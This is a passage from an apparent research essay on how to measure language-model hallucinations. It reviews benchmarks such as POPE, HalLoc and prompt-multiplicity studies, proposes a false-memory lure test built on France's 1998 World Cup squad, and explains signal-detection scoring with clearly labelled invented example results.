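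If a picture shows a plate and a fork but no knife, "knife" would be a good adversarial choice. It serves the same purpose as "sleep" in a DRM list, while the random and popular objects help rule out other explanations. *Efficient Contrastive Decoding with Probabilistic Hallucination Detection* (2025) reports that the full set has 27,000 questions, based on 500 pictures from each of three collections.

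Some early results show why random objects are needed. In one test, the model MultiModal-GPT answered "yes" to 99.97% of the questions in the random condition, so its acceptance of a missing knife would not be evidence of a lure effect. InstructBLIP, another model from 2023, was more discriminating. In all three conditions on one collection, it recognised 95% of the objects that were present. Its accuracy implies that it accepted about 18% of the random absent objects, 30% of the popular ones and 51% of the adversarial ones.

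The 21-point gap between popular and adversarial objects is the best evidence here that association matters, because the comparison helps separate association from how common an object is overall. But labelling errors may explain part of the gap. If annotators overlooked a small knife beside a plate, a correct "yes" would be counted as a hallucination, and such oversights are more likely for objects that usually appear together.

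POPE also includes the picture in the model's input, so it resembles a DRM test with the word list still in the prompt. It can't measure what details a model would fill in about something it learned about only in training.

Researchers still use POPE's three conditions, for instance in *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (2026). *H-POPE* (2024), a later version of POPE, adds questions about properties such as colour and takes some false properties from other objects in the same picture. If a picture shows a red bus and a blue car, the question might be whether the car is red. Such questions resemble the recombined pairs in the fan experiment.

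### Does the question or the picture suggest the answer?

A tempting answer could come from the words of a question or from the rest of the picture. Park, Kim and Kim (2025), in *HalLoc*, call the first a language prior and the second an image prior. For a language prior, the words of the question alone make the false answer more probable than the true one:

P(false answer | question) > P(true answer | question)

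For an image prior, the picture takes the place of the question. Park and colleagues tested both with yes-or-no questions about false but likely combinations, mixed with an equal number of questions whose right answer was "yes". They report accuracy and similar measures, which imply these approximate acceptance rates:

| Subject of the question | Prior | True statements accepted | False statements accepted |
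|---|---|---|---|
| Properties of an object | Language | 29% | 35% |
| Properties of an object | Image | 33% | 29% |
| Relations between objects | Language | 75% | 33% |
| Relations between objects | Image | 74% | 46% |
| Scenes, such as places or weather | Language | 66% | 96% |
| Scenes, such as places or weather | Image | 63% | 97% |

For scenes, nearly all the false statements were accepted, but only about two-thirds of the true ones were. A general habit of answering "yes" would raise acceptance of both, so it doesn't by itself explain this gap. For properties, true and false statements were accepted at similarly low rates.

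The published results from Park and colleagues' test don't include false statements about unlikely scenes. We therefore can't tell whether models accepted the false scenes because those scenes usually go with the objects shown, or whether they would have accepted almost any scene. POPE allows this comparison for objects because it also asks about randomly chosen ones.

### Errors that persist when the prompt changes

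Two models can have the same accuracy on a benchmark while one keeps changing its answers when the prompt changes. Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, call this prompt multiplicity. They tested 16 open models, most of them several years old, on multiple-choice questions from eight benchmarks. They reordered the answer options for some benchmarks, reordered the worked examples in the prompt for others, and paraphrased the text for one.

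They measured ambiguity, which is the share of questions that receive more than one answer across all versions of the prompt. On Med-HALT, a set of medical questions, these two models had almost the same accuracy:

| Model | Accuracy | Ambiguity |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 34.8% | 60.5% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 34.6% | 31.0% |

One question concerned a pregnant woman whose doctors were testing for Lyme disease. Llama 3 8B Instruct kept choosing tetracycline, an antibiotic with known risks in pregnancy, regardless of the order of the options. The base version of the same model made the same error at first but chose other answers when the order changed. The two models' errors would have looked identical in a single run.

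Ganesh and colleagues classified individual questions by the chance that two randomly chosen versions of the prompt would produce the same answer. They treated an answer as persistent if this chance was at least 0.8. If a model gives one answer in 90% of versions and another in 10%, the chance is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, so the answer just qualifies.

By this standard, most errors on TruthfulQA persisted, while a much larger share of errors on Med-HALT varied. Ganesh and colleagues suggest that this reflects TruthfulQA's focus on misconceptions. But they reordered worked examples for TruthfulQA and answer options for Med-HALT, and models may be more sensitive to the order of the options. A fair comparison would require the same change to both tests.

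The study also found that four hallucination detection methods were better at distinguishing persistent answers from changing ones than right answers from wrong ones, much like semantic entropy. Giving models Wikipedia passages made more answers persistently correct but also turned some persistent errors into varying ones. Paraphrasing a question could lead the search program to different passages, which led the model to a different answer.

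As with the Java Trench, repetition alone doesn't show that tetracycline is the typical answer. Researchers would need to know whether the model also answers "tetracycline" to similar questions where another antibiotic is the usual choice.

### Two kinds of error in one score

Kim and colleagues ask different versions of each question. They call an error a semantic illusion if the model answers at least one version correctly, and a confabulation if it answers none correctly. If the model never answers correctly but expresses uncertainty at least once, they put the question in a third group and don't count it as a hallucination.

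They tested Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B on questions from SimpleQA and an older trivia benchmark, TriviaQA. The questions that the models first got wrong were divided as follows:

| Instructions tried | Semantic illusion | Confabulation | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only instructions to answer | 62% | 36% | 2% |
| Also one that allowed "I don't know" | 64% | 4% | 32% |

For most of these questions, some version of the prompt produced the right answer, but an ordinary benchmark would have recorded only an error. The drop in confabulations looks larger than it is, because a single "I don't know" moves a question into the third group even if the model fabricates an answer to every other version.

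A benchmark's mix of errors can affect how well a method for reducing hallucinations appears to work. When only instructions to answer were used, seven methods based on uncertainty corrected an average of 29.5% of the semantic illusions they detected, but only 3.9% of the confabulations. If 80% of the detected errors on a benchmark were semantic illusions and the rest were confabulations, such methods would correct about 24% of all detected errors. If only 20% were semantic illusions, the same methods would correct about 9%.

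In a survey by Kim and colleagues, 23 of 24 researchers who had published on hallucination agreed that it should be distinguished from uncertainty, but only four said they had done so in their own work.

These categories don't identify typical answers either. A model might answer "Lisbon" to nearly every version of a question about an engraver, but the error would count as a semantic illusion if a single version produced "Porto". In a confabulation, the model could name a different wrong town each time.

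### What broad benchmarks do better

A set of conflict items can't estimate how often a model is wrong in ordinary use. Suppose such items make up 2% of the questions people ask, and a model gets half of them wrong but only 5% of the rest. Its overall error rate is then

0.02 × 0.50 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 5.9%

A test made only of conflict items would give an error rate of 50%, but eliminating every error on those items would lower the overall rate by only one percentage point. The *Seinfeld* question gave a similarly exaggerated impression.

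A broad benchmark can cover many more of the subjects people ask about. Jackson and colleagues chose fields that account for 44% of US wages and in which people increasingly use language models. A large set of questions can also be split into published and private ones to check for memorisation. Across 86 models, scores on the two sets in the current version correlated at 0.991, with almost no average difference, so there is little sign that models had memorised the published questions.

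But these benchmarks don't measure ordinary use directly either, because their creators look for difficult questions. Jackson and colleagues wanted questions that only an expert could answer. Fan and colleagues report that GPT-5 models had a hallucination rate of about 1% on LongFact, which asks for long answers about well-documented subjects. On HalluHard, GPT-5's rate was 71.8%. The two rates don't measure quite the same thing, because HalluHard also checks citations. Neither would be a safe estimate for a hospital or law firm that hadn't compared the benchmark's questions with its own.

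## How can a lure test be built for what a model learned in training?

An experimenter could replace the DRM word list with a real set whose members anyone can look up, such as a football squad. The experimenter would then ask the model closed-book questions about a player who seems to belong in the squad but wasn't in it. Researchers have tried most parts of this proposed design separately, but no study of language models seems to have combined them.

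France's squad for the 1998 men's World Cup makes a convenient example. The coach, Aimé Jacquet, took 22 players:

| Position | Players |
|---|---|
| Goalkeepers | Fabien Barthez, Bernard Lama, Lionel Charbonnier |
| Defenders | Laurent Blanc, Vincent Candela, Marcel Desailly, Frank Leboeuf, Bixente Lizarazu, Lilian Thuram |
| Midfielders | Alain Boghossian, Didier Deschamps, Bernard Diomède, Youri Djorkaeff, Christian Karembeu, Emmanuel Petit, Robert Pires, Patrick Vieira, Zinedine Zidane |
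| Forwards | Christophe Dugarry, Stéphane Guivarc'h, Thierry Henry, David Trezeguet |

Jacquet left Claude Makélélé, a midfielder who first played for France in 1995, out of the 1998 squad. Makélélé had spent the previous season at Marseille with Blanc and Dugarry, and before that he played with Karembeu at Nantes. He later played with Zidane at Real Madrid, and in 2006 he reached the World Cup final with Zidane, Vieira and Thuram. Someone who knows all this but doesn't remember the squad could easily think he was in it.

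### Choosing the sets

A suitable set has a complete and undisputed list of members. France's squad meets this condition, but South Africa's at the same tournament is less clear. The goalkeeper Andre Arendse was injured before it started, and his replacement, Paul Evans, was injured soon after arriving. Simon Gopane then sat on the bench for the last two matches. Whether a model is right to list Evans depends on what counts as being in the squad.

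The members also need something in common besides being on the list. Footballers born on the same day form a complete set, but they don't bring any particular outsider to mind. That list would probably work as badly as Deese's list for "butterfly".

The questions also need to be hard enough to produce errors. The best current models probably know France's 1998 squad too well to make many mistakes. shubhamg, whose *Seinfeld* question came from a half-remembered episode, recommends moderately famous facts because models rarely get the most famous ones wrong. A real test would need dozens of sets, including squads that went out early and got less attention.

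### Ranking the absent players

The next step is to find the absent player whom the squad members bring to mind most often. For each candidate lure L, the experimenter calculates

S(L) = (1/n) Σ P(L | member i)

Here n is the number of members, and P(L | member i) is the probability that member i brings L to mind. This is backward associative strength applied to names instead of words.

Suppose an experimenter shows 100 people the name of one squad member, asks each to write down the first other footballer they think of, and repeats this for three more members. These invented results show how many people name each of three players absent from the squad. Nicolas Anelka was a young forward at Arsenal, and Sidney Govou was a forward at Lyon who went to the 2006 World Cup.

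| Name shown | Makélélé | Anelka | Govou |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zidane | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Vieira | 14 | 6 | 1 |
| Karembeu | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Blanc | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| **S(L)** | **0.07** | **0.03** | **0.005** |

Makélélé's total is 28 out of 400, so his S is 0.07. This is the highest of the three, so he becomes the critical lure. The experimenter should record this choice before asking the tested model anything.

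Most people given "Zidane" would probably name another member of the squad, such as Henry, so few would name an outsider. Asking for five names instead of one would help. P(L | member i) would then be the share of people who include L among their five.

Some players also come to mind whatever name people see. To allow for this, the experimenter could show people the names of players from other countries and subtract the rate at which they mention each candidate from that candidate's score. If these rates were 1% for Makélélé, 1% for Anelka and 0.05% for Govou, the corrected scores would be 0.06, 0.02 and 0.0045. Dividing by the rates would be a mistake, because it would give 7, 3 and 10 and make Govou the critical lure on the basis of two answers out of 400.

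The same average can also come from a single strong link. If 28 people named Makélélé after seeing "Karembeu" and nobody named him after the other three, S would still be 0.07. The test would then depend on one former teammate, so it would help to record how many members bring the lure to mind. Comparing lures that have one strong link with lures that have many weak ones would show whether the difference affects models' responses.

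### Three sources of associations

**Human norms.** Surveys of what people associate with each word are the traditional source. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* used one, *Small World of Words*, to write its everyday questions. It took the most common first responses, merged different forms of the same word, and removed responses that were very rare or too general to be useful.

That survey covers ordinary English words, so it probably doesn't include Karembeu. An experimenter would have to run a new one, and asking 100 people about each of the 22 players would produce 2,200 responses. The ranking would also depend on who was asked. English fans might think of Arsenal players, while French fans might think of players who never left France. Neither group's associations would necessarily match those in a model's training text.

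**Counts in a training corpus.** For a model whose training text is public, the experimenter can count how often two names appear together:

P(L | member i) = passages that name both / passages that name member i

If 1,000 passages name Karembeu and 80 of them also name Makélélé, the proportion is 0.08. This is a more direct measure of what the model could have learned than a survey is. Zhang and colleagues similarly checked OLMo's mistakes against Dolma, though only for a few examples.

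The results depend heavily on what counts as a passage. Many web pages list every squad at the tournament, so counting names that appear on the same page would link all 22 French players to the Dutch midfielder Phillip Cocu. Counting only names that appear in the same sentence or short paragraph avoids most of these links.

Names are also hard to count, because "Petit" and "Blanc" are ordinary French words meaning "small" and "white", and many writers leave the accents out of "Makélélé". Facts are even harder to count, because people can word them in many ways. Zhang and colleagues give this as their reason for training models on artificial text, where they could control the counts exactly.

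An experimenter can also collect free associations from a language model by asking which footballers each name brings to mind. This is cheap and works for any set of names. But assistant training can make a model repeat one answer where people would give many, so 100 runs may produce the same name 100 times. The probabilities the model assigns to different names are more informative, if the developer makes them available.

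| Source | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Human norms | Independent of the tested model | Someone has to collect them for most names |
| Corpus counts | Close to what the model learned | Few leading models have public training text |
| A model's associations | Cheap, and available for any name | May share the tested model's habits |

If the three sources agree on Makélélé, the choice of lure doesn't depend much on the method. If they disagree, the experimenter can test each source's top candidate and see which one predicts errors best.

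Similarity is a possible substitute where no association data exist. To find pairs of scientists that a model might confuse, *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* compared their profiles with this score:

similarity score = cosine similarity × m / (m + 7)

Here m is the number of attributes in the shorter profile, and 7 is the median number across all the scientists. The second factor lowers the score of pairs that look alike only because their profiles contain little information. A pair with a cosine similarity of 0.90 but only three attributes scores 0.90 × 3/10 = 0.27, while a pair with a similarity of 0.80 and 14 attributes scores 0.80 × 14/21 = 0.53.

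But similar items may be only weakly associated. For example, seeing Vieira's name may make hardly anybody think of another French midfielder with a similar career. Two candidates can suit a set equally well and still differ widely in how tempting they are, as "normal" and "routine" did in Beato and Arndt's experiment.

### Why the tested model shouldn't choose the lure

The test would be circular if the experimenter chose the lure by asking the tested model who was in the squad and taking the absent player it named most often. The experimenter would be selecting a wrong answer because the model often gives it, then testing whether the model gives it.

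Part of the problem is chance. Suppose a model's wrong answers are spread evenly over 20 absent players, and the experimenter collects 40 of them. Each player should appear twice on average, but the most frequent one will usually appear four to six times by luck. If it appears five times, that player seems to attract 12.5% of the wrong answers instead of the true 5%. Estimating the player's share from a new set of answers would correct this.

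New answers would not solve the rest of the problem. A model might have an unexplained habit of naming Pierre Laigle, a midfielder who played eight times for France. Its own probabilities would make him the critical lure, and new answers would confirm that it often names him. But nobody could have predicted this from the associations people make or those in ordinary text. The result would show that the model is consistent, but not that its fabrications tend to be the typical answer.

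Asking the model for its associations with each squad member is less directly circular, but the same weights produce both the associations and the test answers, so one quirk could affect both. Another company's model would be a safer source of associations, although the two models may have learned from much of the same text.

The tested model's own probabilities can still help someone who only wants to know which of its answers to check. That person can use anything that predicts the model's errors, as long as they test the predictions on new questions.

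### Choosing names for comparison

If a model accepts Makélélé, it might accept almost any footballer. The test therefore needs at least four other names:

| Role | Player | Reason to include him |
|---|---|---|
| Critical lure | Claude Makélélé | The squad members bring him to mind most often |
| Weaker lure | Sidney Govou | He played for France but has weaker links to this squad |
| Unrelated player of similar fame | Phillip Cocu | He shows whether the model tends to answer "yes" |
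| Typical member | Zinedine Zidane | He shows whether the model understands the question |
| Obscure member | Lionel Charbonnier | He shows whether the model knows more than the famous names |

Govou also helps test whether a model has confused the 1998 and 2006 tournaments. He and Makélélé were both in France's 2006 squad, so a model with that confusion should accept both names. A model that accepts only Makélélé is more likely to be relying on his links to the 1998 players. One pair of names isn't enough to tell, especially since Govou is less famous, but the comparison becomes useful over many sets.

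Cocu is a weak control because a model can reject him just for being Dutch, without knowing anything about the French squad. A French player as famous as Makélélé but with few links to the 1998 team would be a better control. The experimenter could match players on fame using the score from *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, which counts Wikipedia page views over six years so that a brief burst of attention doesn't distort it.

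Charbonnier, a reserve goalkeeper, had played for France only once before the tournament. If a model accepts Makélélé more often than Charbonnier, it is relying more on who seems to belong than on who was in the squad. People similarly recognised Alexander Hamilton as a president more often than Franklin Pierce.

Human experiments have one control that is hard to copy. Huff and colleagues used 20 lists, but each student studied only ten. The test included critical lures and other related words from all 20, so the researchers could see how often students accepted the same kinds of word without having studied their lists. These are the results for students who read the words aloud:

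| Absent word | Accepted, list studied | Accepted, list not studied | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical lure, first experiment | 58% | 18% | 40 points |
| Strongly related word, first experiment | 27% | 13% | 14 points |
| Critical lure, second experiment | 66% | 18% | 48 points |
| Weakly related word, second experiment | 20% | 6% | 14 points |

Students accepted strongly related words, such as "sleeves" for the "shirt" list, more often than weakly related ones, such as "tie", even when they hadn't studied the list. Studying it raised acceptance of each by 14 points. Without the unstudied lists, the researchers would have attributed a general preference for certain words to the effect of studying the list.

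Researchers can't remove half the football squads from what a trained model has learned, so the closest equivalent is to ask about the same player and a different squad, such as Makélélé and France's 1986 squad. But he was 13 that year, so a model could reject him on age alone. It could likewise reject him from Italy's 1998 squad on nationality alone. These questions can reveal a habit of saying "yes" to Makélélé, but a "no" is weak evidence that the model lacks it.

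### Wording the questions

Besides asking for the whole squad or about a single player, the experimenter can state something true or false and see whether the model goes along with it. Each question goes into a new conversation:

| Type | Tidy wording | Careless wording |
|---|---|---|
| Free listing | "List the players in France's squad at the 1998 men's World Cup." | "who was in the france squad that won the world cup in 98" |
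| Yes or no | "Was Claude Makélélé in France's squad at the 1998 men's World Cup?" | "makelele was he in the france world cup squad in 98" |
| True premise | "I remember that Makélélé missed the 1998 World Cup. Is that right?" | "makelele missed the 98 world cup didnt he" |
| False premise | "I remember that Makélélé went to the 1998 World Cup. Is that right?" | "makelele went to the 98 world cup didnt he" |

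The free-listing question deliberately leaves out the number 22, because a model that remembers 19 players might invent three more to reach it. Asking the question both with and without the number would show how much the number affects fabrication.

shubhamg used a plain question, a true premise and a false premise in the same way, because each can mislead when used alone. Sonnet 4.6, for example, seemed to know the *Seinfeld* episode only when the user's message supplied the right name.

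A true premise can also cause an error that a direct question doesn't. In tests about the sinking of the *Empress of Ireland*, a Claude model stated an official finding when asked about it directly. When a user stated the same finding, the model disputed it or asked for a source all five times. A model that doubts Makélélé's absence might be doing the same thing, so it is worth checking whether it also doubts true statements about Zidane.

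The test should include carelessly worded questions because many people write that way. A test with only tidy questions would have missed most of the errors that shubhamg found in Opus 4.8. But careless wording doesn't always make errors more likely. With the chat app's standing instructions, Sonnet 5 wrongly corrected the user 8 times out of 36 when the message had no typos, but never when it had typos.

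In a later test, shubhamg put a small mistake in each careless message to see whether the models noticed it. The models corrected it almost every time when the main fact was well known, but only once in eight tries on the *Seinfeld* question. The tidy messages had no such mistake, so this test can't separate the effect of the mistake from the effect of the wording. A squad test could put a mistake in half the careless messages and half the tidy ones, for example by placing the 1998 final in Marseille instead of Saint-Denis.

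### Search, abstention and cost

Search has to be off because it can hide a model's poor memory. When shubhamg offered models an optional search tool, Sonnet 4.6 tried to use it every time, while Opus 4.8 answered from memory in 45 of 48 tries and was wrong in 18 of them. In an ordinary chat app, Sonnet 4.6 would therefore have seemed to have the better memory.

The instructions should say that "I don't know" is an acceptable answer. Otherwise some wrong answers will be forced guesses, which are weak evidence of what a model would claim on its own. But strong encouragement to admit ignorance can make a model decline nearly everything, as the four small models did with questions about invented things. A reasonable compromise is to use the same neutral sentence for every question. The amount of reasoning and any standing instructions should also stay the same.

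Each set has 32 prompts. Thirty come from asking three types of question about each of five players in two wordings, and the other two are free-listing requests. Trying each prompt ten times across 50 sets gives 16,000 answers. At the price shubhamg paid, about $50 for 2,250 answers, the test would cost roughly $360, although longer answers or more expensive models could raise this considerably.

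### Checking what the model knows

A model that puts Makélélé in the squad may lack the relevant fact or may have failed to use it. To find out which, the experimenter can ask, in a separate conversation, a question whose answer rules him out, such as "At which World Cup did Claude Makélélé first play?" (2002). Asking about his first tournament would be less clear, because he also went to the 1996 Olympics.

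| Answer to the separate question | What it suggests if the model also put Makélélé in the 1998 squad |
|---|---|
| 2002 | The model had the fact but didn't use it |
| 1998 | The model gives a consistent false account, which it may have learned or inferred |
| "I don't know", or a different year each time | The model filled a gap |

An open question about the year is harder to get right by luck than the yes-or-no checks in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Asking it several times in different words also helps, because one failure doesn't prove the model lacks the fact.

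Right answers need the same check. In that study, DeepSeek V3.2 without reasoning got both supporting facts right for only 62% of the scientists it chose correctly. Similarly, a model might reject Makélélé because it has learned who was in the squad, because it has learned that he first played at a World Cup in 2002, or because it tends to answer "no". Its answers about Charbonnier and Govou help to distinguish these explanations.

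### What can spoil an item?

**A lure can fail because the absence is famous.** Anelka's omission made headlines in Britain, so a model may have learned specifically that he missed the tournament. He otherwise seems a good lure, since he had started playing for France that April. Corpus counts can make this problem worse. Articles about the omission mention Anelka together with players who did go, so the coverage that makes him easy to reject also raises his score. An experimenter should read a sample of the passages behind a high score before choosing a lure.

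**An old list included the lure.** Jacquet first named 28 players and then dropped six, including Anelka and Laigle. A newspaper article from before the cut could correctly describe both as members of the squad, so a model that lists Laigle may be repeating that article rather than filling a gap. Makélélé is a better lure because he wasn't among the six.

**The right answer can change.** *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* warns that the scientists in its questions may win new awards or move to new jobs. A question about someone who never received a Nobel Prize needs to be rechecked every October. Questions about a fixed date in the past, such as who was in France's 1998 squad, avoid most of this work.

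**Someone has already published the falsehood.** If a fan has written that Makélélé won the World Cup in 1998, a model that makes the same claim could be copying the fan, the same difficulty as with the seahorse emoji. When the training corpus is public, the experimenter can search it for the claim, although an exact-word search will miss paraphrases. For other models, a web search can at least identify the worst cases. Removing every lure that anyone has got wrong would be too strict, since people make mistakes about good lures too.

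**The model agrees with the user.** A model that says "yes" to the false premise but "no" to the plain question has shown agreement, not a false memory. The experimenter should therefore keep the results for each type of question separate. As another check, the experimenter can ask "Did Makélélé miss the 1998 World Cup?" in some conversations, because the correct answer is then "yes".

A model tested on questions it wrote may find them easier, as Gemini perhaps did in TrapQA, or may have avoided writing questions that would confuse it. The squad test largely avoids this problem because its names come from a public list and its wording from a fixed template. If a test needs new text, a person or a model that won't take the test can write it.

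People still have to review the items. TrapQA's researchers removed everyday questions where both options were defensible, the wrong option was implausible, or the answer required specialist knowledge, and a lure test needs similar checks. For instance, if Govou was too young to have been a realistic choice in 1998, a model could reject him because of his age, however well he fits the squad.

Later models may train on a published test. Other tournaments provide plenty of new sets, so the experimenter can publish some and keep the rest private.

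### From squads to single facts

Many questions have only one right answer and no list of members. The experimenter can then use a group of similar cases to find the typical answer. For the birthplace of a Portuguese engraver, the group might be all other Portuguese engravers with a known birthplace:

T(a) = similar cases with answer a / all similar cases

If 40 of 100 engravers come from Lisbon, T(Lisbon) is 0.40. If no other town has a higher share, Lisbon is the typical answer. A question about an engraver from Porto is then a conflict item, and one about an equally obscure engraver from Lisbon is a control. The experimenter has to choose the group beforehand, because a different group, such as people with the same surname, might have a different typical answer.

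The 1998 squad can also provide conflict items, such as "Who wore number 9 for France at the 1998 World Cup?" The right answer is Guivarc'h, but teams often give that number to their main striker, which suggests Henry or Trezeguet, the forwards who later became most famous. To decide which of those two is the typical answer, the experimenter could ask football fans to name a French striker of the period, without mentioning the number.

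Number 13, which Diomède wore, makes a good matched control because it doesn't suggest any particular position. He and Guivarc'h both played for Auxerre, and each had six appearances for France before the tournament. Guivarc'h started the final, so his number should be easier to recall. If models still name Henry more often for number 9 than for number 13, the association with strikers is probably responsible. If they name him equally often for both, they may just be naming a famous squad member.

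Number 14, which Boghossian wore, would be a poor control because Henry wore 14 for years at Arsenal. Number 10 is useful because the typical answer, a team's main playmaker, matches the correct one, Zidane. A model that does well on number 10 and badly on number 9 might be giving the typical answer both times, but Zidane's fame could also explain the difference, so the comparison with Diomède matters more.

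Stories provide similar material. shubhamg suggests looking for a scene in which one character does something that seems more typical of another, then checking it against the script before testing a model, because fans' summaries may already contain the mistake.

The same approach can test for more harmful errors. According to shubhamg, ChatGPT falsely described Brian Hood, who had exposed a bribery scandal in Australia, as one of the people convicted over it. A conflict item based on a case like this would ask what role a whistleblower played, with "offender" as the lure. The matched control would ask about an equally well-known person who was convicted in the same scandal, so "offender" would be both the typical answer and the true one. For such tests, shubhamg used people who had died and cases with a settled record, which reduces the risk of spreading a false accusation against a living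 person.

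## How are the answers scored and turned into a map?

To score a lure test, the experimenter compares how often a language model accepts tempting absent names with how often it accepts real members and less tempting absent names. If the difference holds over many sets, a statistical model can use it to predict where the language model will fabricate on new questions. These predictions form a map, which is useful only if it finds errors better than a simple rule such as distrusting answers about obscure people.

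### Scoring yes-or-no answers

Suppose an experimenter has built items for 200 squads, like the one for France in 1998, and has asked a model about five players for each. These invented results show how often it answered "yes":

| Kind of name | Example | "Yes" answers | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical member | Zidane | 98% | 2.05 |
| Obscure member | Charbonnier | 80% | 0.84 |
| Critical lure | Makélélé | 24% | −0.71 |
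| Weaker lure | Govou | 9% | −1.34 |
| Unrelated player | Cocu | 1% | −2.33 |

The last column converts each percentage into z, the point on a standard bell curve (mean 0, standard deviation 1) below which that percentage of the curve lies. For example, 98% becomes 2.05. The conversion stretches the ends of the scale, so going from 98% to 99% adds 0.27 to z, while going from 50% to 51% adds only 0.03.

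Psychologists use these positions to calculate d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), which measures how well someone tells two kinds of item apart:

d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

Hits are the share of real members that the model accepts, and false alarms are the share of absent names that it accepts. The calculation of d′ assumes that each name gives the model some amount of evidence for membership, and that the model answers "yes" when the evidence passes a threshold. d′ is the distance between the average evidence for members and for absent names, measured in standard deviations, so it is 0 if the model can't tell them apart.

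| Comparison | Calculation | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Typical members and unrelated players | 2.05 + 2.33 | 4.38 |
| Typical members and critical lures | 2.05 + 0.71 | 2.76 |
| Obscure members and critical lures | 0.84 + 0.71 | 1.55 |

The d′ of 4.38 with unrelated players shows that the model understands the question and knows something about the squads. Replacing those players with critical lures lowers d′ by 1.62, but this drop overstates the effect of association because the model can reject Cocu, an unrelated player, for being Dutch. Govou, a weaker lure, is French, so the 0.63 gap in d′ between critical and weaker lures is a stricter measure. If the critical lures are better known, this gap still needs to be adjusted for fame.

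The score of 1.55 matters most to someone asking about a reserve goalkeeper. It reflects both the fifth of obscure members that the model misses and the critical lures it accepts, which are about a quarter of the total.

If the model accepts none of the unrelated players, z is infinite and d′ can't be calculated. The usual remedy is to add 0.5 to the number of "yes" answers and 1 to the number of questions, so 0 out of 200 becomes 0.5 out of 201, with a z of −2.81. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) uses this kind of correction when measuring how well models tell unsafe requests from safe ones.

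### A lure effect or a readiness to say "yes"?

This table compares the original model with two other invented models that each accept 54% of the critical lures, but for different reasons:

| | Original model | Readier to say "yes" | More drawn to the lure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical members accepted | 98% | 99.8% | 98% |
| Obscure members accepted | 80% | 95% | 80% |
| Critical lures accepted | 24% | 54% | 54% |
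| Weaker lures accepted | 9% | 29% | 9% |
| Unrelated players accepted | 1% | 6% | 1% |
| d′, obscure members and critical lures | 1.55 | 1.55 | 0.74 |
| c, obscure members and unrelated players | 0.74 | −0.06 | 0.74 |

The model that is more biased toward answering "yes" has a lower threshold for every name, which adds 0.8 to each z. It accepts more than twice as many critical lures as the original model, but distinguishes them from obscure members equally well. In the model that is more susceptible to the lure, only the acceptance rate for critical lures rises, so d′ falls by half.

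The last row shows the criterion, a measure of the threshold:

c = −½ [z(hits) + z(false alarms)]

A lower c means the model answers "yes" more readily. This criterion is best calculated from the unrelated players, because a strong lure effect would also lower it if it were calculated from the critical lures.

*Machine Psychometrics* (2026) describes the same two sources of hallucination, a failure to discriminate and a criterion that is too liberal. These need different remedies. Instructions to be cautious might make the criterion stricter, but they wouldn't help a model distinguish Makélélé from Charbonnier.

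Experiments on other tasks suggest that the distinction between d′ and the criterion works reasonably well for language models. In *Represented but misread* (2026), attempts to bias models' judgements reliably moved the criterion in all 14 usable comparisons but changed d′ in only three. Changing the order of the answer options moved the criterion by an average of 0.78 and d′ by 0.16. The criterion therefore depends on both the model and the prompt, so if one score comes from tidy questions and another from careless ones, the difference shouldn't be attributed to the model alone.

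Temperature controls how random a model's output is. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) predicted that changing it would move only the criterion, but found that it also changed sensitivity, so the experimenter should keep it fixed.

Looking at hits and false alarms together also helps explain a change in results between two prompts. *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure* (2026) asked models to decide whether to apply a user's stored preference, with or without also writing the reply. Writing the reply generally raised both correct and incorrect uses of the preference, which suggests bias. If correct uses had fallen while incorrect ones rose, a loss of sensitivity would have been the more likely explanation.

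Percentages near 0% or 100% leave little room for either kind of change to appear. Where a developer makes probabilities available, the experimenter can instead use the log-odds of "yes" over "no", as Cao and colleagues did in the fan experiment. These may show that a model comes much closer to accepting Makélélé than Cocu, even if it rejects both every time.

### Counting false names in a list

A yes-or-no question supplies the lure, so free listing is better evidence of what a model would invent by itself. The experimenter takes the false entries, meaning the listed players who weren't in the squad, and calculates

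lure share = false entries naming the critical lure / all false entries

Suppose ten requests for France's squad produce 12 false entries, and six of them are Makélélé. The lure share is 50%, but a model might name him often just because he is famous.

To estimate the effect of fame, the experimenter lists the absent players who could plausibly have been chosen and gives each a fame score, f. If there are 26 such players, and Anelka scores 50, Makélélé 30 and the others 5 each, the scores total 200. If the model picked wrong names in proportion to fame, it would name Makélélé in 30/200, or 15%, of its false entries.

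Models may favour famous names by more or less than this, so a more flexible formula is

expected share of the lure = f(lure)ᵇ / Σ f(player)ᵇ

When b is 0, fame makes no difference, and Makélélé's expected share is 1 in 26, or 3.8%. It is 15% when b is 1 and 22.5% when b is 2. No value of b raises it much above 23%, because Anelka takes most of the entries when b is higher, so in this example fame can't explain a share of 50%. The experimenter can estimate b from other squads, using only absent players with weak links to the members.

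The result for one squad could still be due to chance, so the experimenter averages the difference between the observed and expected shares over all squads. Each squad should count equally, or a few squads with dozens of false entries will dominate the average. The experimenter must also report how many squads had no false entries and how many real members the model listed, because a model can avoid false entries by naming only the five most famous players.

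### Counting abstentions

A model that declines to answer has neither accepted the lure nor shown that it can reject it. Suppose that, of 100 questions about critical lures, a model answers "yes" to 24, answers "no" to 36 and declines 40. Its false-alarm rate is 24% of all questions, which is how often users would receive a false claim, and 40% of the questions it answered, which is how often it is wrong when it answers.

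The experimenter should report both the error rate and the abstention rate, because each can mislead alone. On shubhamg's original message about *Seinfeld*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 both had an error rate of zero. But shubhamg also found that Sonnet declined to answer in 5 of 36 tries and Haiku in 17.

Comparing models only on the questions each one answered favors a model that declines hard questions over one that attempts them, because the first is scored on an easier set. The experimenter can partly correct for this by also comparing the models on questions that both answered.

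The simplest rule for d′ is to count any answer other than a clear "yes" as a rejection, for both real members and lures. A model that declines questions about Charbonnier then loses hits, as it should. "Probably, but I'm not certain" needs its own category, because an answer the model marks as a guess is not a fabrication.

### How many observations are there?

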